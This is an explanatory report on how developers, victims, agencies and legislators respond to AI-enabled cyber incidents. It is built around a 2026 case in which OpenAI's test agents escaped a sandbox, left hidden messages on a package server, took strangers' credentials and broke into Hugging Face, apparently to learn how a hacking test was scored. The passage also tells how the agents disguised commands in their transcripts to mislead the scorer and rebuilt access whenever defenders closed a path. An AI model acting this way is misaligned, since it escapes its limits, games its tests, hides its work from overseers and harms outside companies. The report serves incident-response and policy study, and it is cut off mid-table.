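# Responding to AI-enabled cyber incidents: disclosure, release decisions and questions from Congress

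## Two kinds of AI-enabled intrusion and who has to respond

An AI-enabled cyber incident is an intrusion into a computer system in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model did a substantial part of the work. In the United States, the response involves the company that developed the model, the organisation whose systems were entered, a California emergency office, several federal agencies and Congress. Statutes require some of their actions, and others are voluntary. European rules bind several of the same companies.

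AI-enabled intrusions fall into two kinds. In a misuse incident, an outside person directs the model. In September 2025, for example, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to target about 30 organisations. In an autonomous incident, the model breaks into a system that no person told it to attack. In July 2026, for example, models that the AI company OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

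The division of labour after either kind is still unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the federal government, brought together more than 400 people in May 2026 to discuss how to manage these incidents. In November, in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the institute still counted the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that need clarifying. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies now use where they wrote "AI" as late as May.)

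### Basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the program turns inputs, such as written requests, into useful outputs. On its own, a model only produces text or other output. An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Many agents can work at the same time and share information, as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

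Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that separates them from the internet and from the company's other systems. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because agents need some resources from outside. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a sandbox that let agents fetch software packages through an internal server. The agents escaped through that server with the help of a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone finds or exploits it. No patch exists at that point, so even a company that installs every update is exposed.

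A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm or carrying it out. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it, or limit who gets access. They can also add a classifier, a separate program that reads the model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Developers sometimes switch guardrails off to measure what a model could do without them, as OpenAI had done in July.

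Guardrails can also block people with good reasons for their requests. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' guardrails blocked their requests, which contained many real attack commands. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor how people use their copies or take the copies back.

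### The developer as supplier and as source

In a misuse incident, the developer is much like a cloud company whose customer launches attacks from rented servers. It can close the accounts, warn the targets it can identify and pass what it knows to the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes this kind of work by a team dedicated to investigating misuse. But the developer cannot clean up the victims' networks, and the attackers, still at large, can open new accounts or move to another model.

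In an autonomous incident, the developer is the source of the intrusion and can stop it by shutting down its own test, whereas a supplier cannot shut down a hacker's operation. The victim might seek compensation from the developer, which gives the developer a motive to disclose little when the victim most needs its records. The police have no obvious suspect. Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent.

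How much of the work a model did alone does not determine which kind of incident it was. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the 2025 campaign without human involvement, according to Anthropic figures that Senator Hassan's office (2025) cited in a letter. The letter called such operations "autonomous AI cyberattacks", but the campaign was still a misuse incident because hackers directed it. The July test was the opposite case. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test that prompts models to carry out advanced exploitation, according to the company's first post on the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they went there looking for the test's solutions.

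Federal agencies make nearly the same distinction. In October 2026, NIST's AI centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, joint guidance on incidents during training and testing. It defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on their task or the means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. The definition excludes misuse, and it seems to exclude an intermediate case in which an outsider plants instructions on a web page and somebody else's agent follows them.

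In another respect, the federal category is wider than the autonomous incident because it doesn't require a break-in. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on the internal package server, using login details the company had given them. They exploited no flaw, and the notes were not an intrusion. The notes could still count as a control incident if one judges the actions significant. This distinction has some practical importance because OpenAI acknowledges that early signals of this sort could have prompted a faster response.

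Developers could also help victims, regardless of who caused the harm. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter on AI-enabled attacks, urging frontier AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. Axios noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines.

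### Who holds which information

The developer of a hosted model has logs of the instructions the model received, the text it produced and the commands it issued. The victim's network logs record what ran on its machines, which credentials the intruder used and what data left the network, but neither set of logs is enough on its own to reconstruct an incident.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and could trace the intruder's path through its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. In its disclosure, it suggested either a hosted model whose guardrails someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, and both suggestions were wrong. A victim may therefore be unable to tell from its own evidence whether an intrusion is misuse or an autonomous incident, and so whether to look for a criminal or a laboratory.

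OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its staff saw suspicious activity on their own servers but, by the company's account, at first had no indication of a link to Hugging Face. The two companies discovered the link by comparing findings. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Readers need both companies' published accounts as well. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI, not Hugging Face, named the software through which the agents had reached the internet.

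In a misuse incident the developer may well notice first, because the attackers' instructions pass through its servers. The developer doesn't have this advantage with an open-weight model, because any logs are on the attackers' machines.

Government agencies and Congress have neither set of logs unless someone hands them over. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about an event that meets a given definition. Authorities may never learn of an event that doesn't meet the definition unless the company volunteers it.

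A company's public disclosure does not always establish when the government learned of an intrusion. In December 2025, after Anthropic had published its report on the espionage campaign, Senators Margaret Hassan and Joni Ernst still had to ask the National Cyber Director when the company had notified the government. Two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Forlini could not establish when the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had learned of the intrusion, and the bureau declined to comment.

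### The American bodies and their powers

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers a short list of serious events. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public, who can use the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office can pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. It cannot impose penalties, because the state's attorney general enforces the law.

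Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could be useful for autonomous incidents, because the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was one that OpenAI never meant to release. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and companies may be able to redact trade secrets even from the copies that legislators receive, as CalMatters (2025) reported. From 2027, the office will produce a report on the incidents reported to it. New York and Illinois have also passed AI laws with reporting duties.

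CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps organisations defend their networks and recover from attacks. It also issues warnings and guidance. It pays particular attention to critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking whose failure would endanger the public. In September 2026 it was finalising an incident-reporting regulation and preparing to fill hundreds of vacancies (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Its standing within the government is uncertain. The White House left it out of its AI task force, and experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). At a confirmation hearing in November, the nominee for CISA director avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities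 (Geller 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

The Commerce Department's specialist AI centre, part of NIST, is the industry's main point of contact with the federal government and tests models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. In May 2026 it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It therefore probably has more technical knowledge of the models than the other bodies do. However, the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* rest on voluntary agreements and include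 no power to demand an incident report or block a release.

The centre is also small. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

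The National Cyber Director heads a separate White House office, which Congress created in 2021 to coordinate federal cybersecurity policy. The director can bring agencies together and find out which of them is handling an incident, but does not regulate AI companies. The FBI and other law enforcement agencies handle criminal investigations.

Congress can pass laws, hold hearings and ask questions. Recipients don't have to answer a letter from individual members, such as the one from Hassan and Ernst, but a committee can subpoena documents and testimony. After the November 2026 elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised AI companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to prepare for inquiries beginning early in the new Congress.

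### The order of the tasks

The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is a starting point. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Under reporting, the agencies list affected parties first, then government, then the public. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, so it fits autonomous incidents better than misuse. It does not cover liability, product release or congressional oversight.

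With those added, the sequence is roughly as follows. The steps overlap because many reporting deadlines run from discovery, which is when the law treats a company as knowing of an incident. A company may therefore have to file while it is still containing the damage.

1. Find and stop the intrusion, and preserve the logs.
2. Tell the victim, along with any other company whose accounts or software the model used.
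3. File the reports that AI safety laws and general cybersecurity laws require.
4. Publish an account and let outsiders check it.
5. Deal with regulators' follow-up and with claims for damages.
6. Test the guardrails against what the incident revealed.
7. Decide whether to release the model, and to whom, with government review where it applies.
8. Answer questions from Congress.

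## Finding the intrusion, stopping it and telling the victim

Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion before OpenAI did. An alert led OpenAI to shut down its tests on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By then, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages for more than two months. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and a blog post it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). All times are in UTC.

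| Date (2026) | Event | Days before OpenAI's alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents on OpenAI's internal package server | 68 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity | 54 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | 22 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails | 14 |
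| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on the rebuilt server | 12 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | 11 |
| 10 July | Agents collect 14 Hugging Face credentials | 9 |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | 8 |
| 13 July | Last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct | 6 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 3 |
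| 19 July | OpenAI's alert; staff begin stopping the tests | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | |

### From a missing file to Hugging Face's servers

The problem began when agents were given tasks they could not complete. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet exercise that required files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get out through the package server, and saved a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

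The model chiefly responsible for the intrusion came later. The programmer Simon Willison compiled a chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to his chronology, OpenAI began training this "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. The model could read the messages that earlier models had left. Agents gained administrator rights over the server on 26 June, and by 4 July they were using it so heavily that it stopped working.

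After the rebuild, OpenAI resumed ExploitGym, the hacking test described in section 1. Some of its 898 tasks may have no solution, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A later report by the evaluation nonprofit METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks the agents went to Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. Many agents already had the string of characters that would have earned a pass, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it.

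On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. The next day they found the 14 credentials in a public dataset. On 11 July they uploaded specially prepared datasets to Hugging Face, whose servers process uploaded data automatically. This gave them internal passwords and then the ability to run commands. In under 13 hours they went from one processing server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

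### How Hugging Face found it

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and it detected the intrusion after this system linked several of them. In its notice of Thursday 16 July, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents had entered the previous Saturday, so detection probably took about two days. Hugging Face also announced fixes, including alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

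To get the agents out, Hugging Face closed the data-processing routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. It is unclear how much the defenders' work helped end the attack, because METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons it could not establish.

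While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they used as a base, which made a detailed post-mortem possible. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the post-mortem's summary, which covers the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face compared the recovered logs with those of its own platform and concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and had read some operational records of search queries. Most of the agents' actions failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive cloud command, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

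### What the intervals measure

Agents communicated without permission for 68 days, from 12 May to 19 July, before an alert led OpenAI to shut the tests down. Some of the company's employees had seen part of the problem by late May. The intrusion into Hugging Face took place in the last ten days of the 68.

The agents had the Hugging Face credentials for nine days, from 10 to 19 July, before OpenAI's own alarm went off. That figure is closer to what a victim would want to know, but it is not quite the time OpenAI took to detect the intrusion, because the alarm concerned activity on OpenAI's servers and staff needed another day to connect it with Hugging Face. Nine days also passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July and OpenAI's warning on 20 July, which came too late to prevent any damage there.

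The starting date could also be set earlier. On 13 May, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents found six more tokens and used them to create repositories on the site and set up a relay to the internet. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July intrusion. Still, the agents were using strangers' accounts without permission, and on a strict reading these were small intrusions. Counting from 13 May, the alert came after 67 days.

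OpenAI thinks it could have caught the July attack in time. It was already monitoring models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, on many training runs but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

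### Who knew about the message board

OpenAI's staff encountered the agents' behaviour at least three times before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents on the internet, which they should not have been able to access. On 27 June, a security tool detected systematic probing of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

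On 5 July, a security team investigating the failed server found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. This time the company took the server offline and opened an incident. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the response didn't know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. They therefore treated the incident only as a server compromise. Rebuilding the server also erased the board, but the agents had a new one within three days.

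An earlier report, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), based on the Black Hat talk, says that OpenAI "cleared the message board" after the outage, which could mean that staff knew what they were deleting. The more detailed August account calls the clearing a side effect. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that account, because METR's assignment did not include OpenAI's own investigation.

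One plausible reason the knowledge was not shared is that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, as OpenAI's technical report observes. A researcher who sees agents swapping hints may regard it as cheating on a test, which is common in training, whereas a security engineer who sees a strange administrator account looks for the flaw that allowed it. Each has a reasonable explanation for half of the evidence. This reason is less convincing for 27 June, when responders had both halves.

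OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only "could have". The company is now writing a common procedure for security, safety and alignment staff. The procedure will define which behaviour they must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop a test or approve a restart.

### The decision to resume testing

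OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, about two days after it opened the incident. Axios reported that the company believed it had fixed the problem, and it had reason to think so. Engineers had removed a shared login that the agents had exploited, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could send to it. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. OpenAI also uses the tests for safety, to learn what a model can do before deciding on its guardrails. Someone who knew only about the compromised server may have seen little benefit in delaying them further.

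However, OpenAI had repaired only the flaws it knew about, and the agents had just shown that they could find unknown ones. Cleaning the server removed the old messages but not the model's tendency to look for ways out. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

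OpenAI could also have restarted testing with its chain-of-thought monitors switched on, or without a package server that had its own internet connection. After the intrusion, it made this monitoring a requirement for such tests and removed the package server from the test environment.

In a letter of 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the charge slightly differently, as a failure to take more drastic action once researchers knew that agents had gone rogue. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* presents the charge as well founded because OpenAI's own account includes both the late-May observation and the July restart. In its reply, quoted in CyberScoop's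 *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI pointed to its investigation and published report but did not defend the restart.

Recklessness ordinarily means taking a known risk. If the people who approved the restart had never heard of the message board, their decision looks more like carelessness, unless the company is treated as knowing everything that any employee knew. State attorneys general seem to lean towards that broader view. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) says the company was "on notice of the risks" because of several earlier red flags. Recklessness fits 27 June better than 7 July, because on 27 June the responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, and the test went on.

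### Stopping the runs

The 19 July alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of a machine underlying the test environment. An administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 lasted until 00:55 the next morning.

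Shutting everything down took longer still. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting and cut the test environment's outside connections. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the responsible family of research models, but they later found another saved version still in light use and stopped it on 29 July. A company that wants to move faster needs a list of where each version of a model is running and a way to halt them all together. OpenAI says it is building tools for this.

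For the most severe alerts, it now also expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the responders' uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop. But false alarms will interrupt expensive research, which is presumably why the rule covers only the most severe alerts.

In a misuse incident, the developer bans the attackers' accounts, as Anthropic did during the 2025 espionage campaign, while the model keeps running for everyone else. A ban cuts off the attackers' access to the model but not to any victim's network they have already entered, and the attackers can infer from it that they have been noticed. It therefore makes sense to prepare the warnings to targets before closing the accounts, or to send them at the same time.

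### Preserving the logs and restricting the model

Responders should copy the evidence before they clean up. OpenAI preserved the compromised server's storage on 5 July, before rebuilding the server. Evidence may also be on other people's systems. The agents had kept stolen credentials and other files in a stranger's account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Some of these files were public, and OpenAI had to preserve the files and then have them removed. Agents also copied some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets on its site, so a search for stolen data has to include public pages.

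The model's transcripts are not sufficient evidence. Agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they experimented with making them show a different command from the one they ran. METR found small-scale disguises of this kind in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but responders will still want network and machine logs for comparison, stored where agents cannot change them.

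In a misuse incident, the transcripts belong to customers' accounts. The developer should save them, along with registration and payment details, before any routine deletion, because these records may be the best evidence of who the attackers are. After an autonomous incident, responders need the logs mainly to find out what the model did and why.

The next step is to lock the model's weights so that nobody restarts the model by accident or for an unrelated experiment. OpenAI moved the research model to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. But locking up one model does not remove anything it left behind. On 19 July, a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to create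 new administrator credentials.

A developer responding to misuse would more likely tighten its classifiers or limit access to risky functions than restrict the model's weights. Restricting the weights is seldom practical because thousands of legitimate customers may depend on the same model.

### Telling the victim

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it wrote again, asking Hugging Face to cancel the credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face's reply led the companies to compare their findings, as section 1 described.

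OpenAI sent that second message before it knew it was responsible, and the message was how it found out. A developer that waits for certainty before warning a possible victim may therefore lose its quickest way to confirm whether it was responsible. A short message listing exposed credentials, server names and times requires no admission of guilt, and the recipient can check it against its own logs within hours. This weakens the argument for waiting, which is that a mistaken warning takes up the recipient's time and may embarrass the sender. The developer can send further messages as the investigation progresses.

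The victim also has people to notify. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact affected customers directly. According to the state attorneys general, the company had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI discovered its own role.

OpenAI then disclosed the incident publicly within a day. It had been slower to disclose another case, in which its agents used a German programming wiki as a message board. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it.

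A developer responding to misuse often has trouble working out whom to warn. The attackers' instructions may name their targets, including some they have not yet broken into, so a warning may prevent a break-in. But the developer cannot tell a target that the danger is over, whereas after an autonomous incident it can say that it has stopped the source, if it has checked. OpenAI was still finding active versions of the research models nine days after it first notified Hugging Face.

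### Warning software makers and finding other victims

When a model has exploited a zero-day, every other user of the software is exposed until its maker issues a fix. The package server ran JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI reported the first serious flaw to JFrog on 6 July and others after the intrusion. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog eventually credited OpenAI in its release notes with reporting eight flaws.

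OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, did not name the product because JFrog was still working on a patch. OpenAI named it a week later. This is the usual compromise in software security, because naming a flawed product early lets its users take precautions but also shows attackers where to look. In a misuse incident, the developer has the same duty towards software makers, but it is more urgent because the attackers also know about the flaw and can keep exploiting it after they lose their accounts.

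The search for other victims continued after the first disclosure. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read the contents of the remaining two. OpenAI had also found a few accounts that agents had entered during other tests. It did not name the services publicly but said it would notify their owners.

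It can be hard to identify the victim. Modal insisted that nobody had compromised its platform, because the agents had entered an application that one of its customers had left unsecured. Hugging Face agreed and amended its post-mortem. A developer may be able to identify only the hosting company, which then has to pass the warning on to its customer.

After someone misuses a model, investigators would look for other accounts run by the same people and search their instructions to the model for further targets. After an autonomous incident, investigators have to review other tests of the same model and of similar ones, including tests that raised no alarm. Other companies also face the question of whether their own models have caused similar incidents. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according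 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

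## Which reports AI safety laws require

OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion under any American AI safety law. In July 2026 California was the only state with such a law in force, and a state official later told legislators that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. New York and Illinois laws with the same threshold take effect on 1 January 2027, but they might not require a company to report a similar intrusion either. European rules have a lower threshold and probably covered the incident, although lawyers disagree.

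### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, apply to "frontier models". These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one must report any critical safety incident involving it. All three states define that term in nearly identical words, as any of the following:

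1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

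A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

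Under SB 53, every category of reportable incident except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign spy stole the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that result in harm. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use wider wording, under which a theft of weights also counts if it damages property.

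Misuse incidents are even less likely to qualify. The deception category requires the model to deceive its developer, but in a misuse incident the customer usually does the deceiving. Even a very destructive attack might not count as a catastrophic risk, because the model must act without meaningful human oversight, and hackers who choose the targets and approve the main steps arguably provide it. A court might reject this argument, since legislators are very unlikely to have meant supervision by criminals, but the wording permits it. If SB 53 had been in force, the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code would almost certainly have fallen outside the definition.

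### Deadlines, contents and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
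| Start of the clock | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

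If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert the authority suited to the danger, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The reports are brief, and developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident arose from internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to.

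Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face these penalties. A smaller developer that did not report an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

Illinois does not require large developers to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to report incidents begins in 2027 because the statute sets no later date for it. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion ten days later, so legislators could not have tested the definition against it.

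New York's law is also limited to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which could matter for autonomous incidents. A model on sale to the public will nearly always meet this condition, but an unreleased model might not if the developer's staff and servers are all elsewhere.

All three states let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead, once the state has designated it as equivalent. Illinois would accept only a standard that also requires independent audits. New York requires the developer to send the state copies of the federal reports when it submits them to the federal government.

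### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face intrusion

Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the incident against this definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, shortly after OpenAI admitted its role. They ruled out the three harm categories because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category, deception, applies only if every element is met.

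They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, because the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. Alternatively, the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task. At the time, there was no public information on whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The disguised commands described in section 2, which METR reported in late August, are some of the missing evidence. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect its own logs. That may not matter legally, because the statute covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" monitoring, and this wording does not clearly require the techniques to succeed.

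There are still good arguments that the agents' conduct was not deception. They disguised commands because they expected the test's scorer to read them, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is not part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The agents certainly defeated a control when they escaped the sandbox, but they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which is more like breaking in than deceiving someone.

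SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. Press accounts have made it sound broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena point out that it was not, as far as they knew, meant to involve an attack on a real company. The exception fits the events of May even less well, because the message board grew out of ordinary training tasks.

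Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They argue that an ability to hack without supervision makes a model more dangerous, but that most improvements in AI do too. The intrusion also caused little financial loss and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute.

The point about small losses is the weaker part of this argument, because the element concerns the risk that an incident demonstrates, and a harmless incident can demonstrate a serious risk. The definition of catastrophic risk also names unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and both happened in July. But the size of the risk remains a problem, because it is a big step from agents that steal information about a test to agents that might do $1 billion of damage. The statute gives no method for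 judging whether an incident has materially increased the odds.

California's emergency office reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. A spokesperson added that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke before METR published its evidence of disguised commands. That evidence strengthens the case for deception but adds little to the case for catastrophic risk, so his conclusion still looks defensible. However, the attorney general, rather than the office, enforces the law and could take a different view.

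Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the definition is circular. A developer has to know whether its model was deceptive, and whether the incident points to a greater danger to the public, before it has to report anything, but officials would need the report to judge those questions. The developer also makes the initial judgement alone, and it has obvious reasons to decide that nothing reportable has happened. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

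### When the clock starts

If the incident had qualified as a critical safety incident, SB 53 would have given OpenAI 15 days to report it after "discovering" it, a term the law does not define. OpenAI's staff learned part of what was going on on several occasions (see Section 2), and each gives a different deadline. The last column shows the deadline under the New York and Illinois rule, assuming the rule had been in force and the facts known on that date were enough to start the reporting period.

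| Possible discovery (2026) | What staff had learned | California deadline | 72-hour deadline |
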